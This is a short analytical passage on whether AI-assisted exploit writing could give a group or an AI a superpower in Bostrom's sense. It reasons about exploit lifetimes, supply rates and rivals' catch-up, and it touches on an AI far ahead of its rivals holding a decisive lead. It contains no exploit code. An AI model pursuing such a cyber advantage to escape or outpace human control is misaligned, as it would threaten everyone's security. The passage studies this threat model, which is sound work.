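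A steady supply of exploits can partly make up for this decline. If each exploit remains useful for 30 days, a group that writes one every 30 days has one useful exploit at a time, while a group that writes one a day has 30. The larger supply would let the group attack many more kinds of software, if it keeps finding suitable flaws.

Even 30 exploits would not be a superpower in Bostrom's sense, which requires an ability greater than everyone else's combined. Rival attackers and defenders have obtained comparable models within months, and a lead in exploit writing lasts only while others have neither the model nor the patch. An AI far ahead of all its rivals could hold a much larger lead, but experiments with models that many organisations can use don't show what such an AI could do with that lead.
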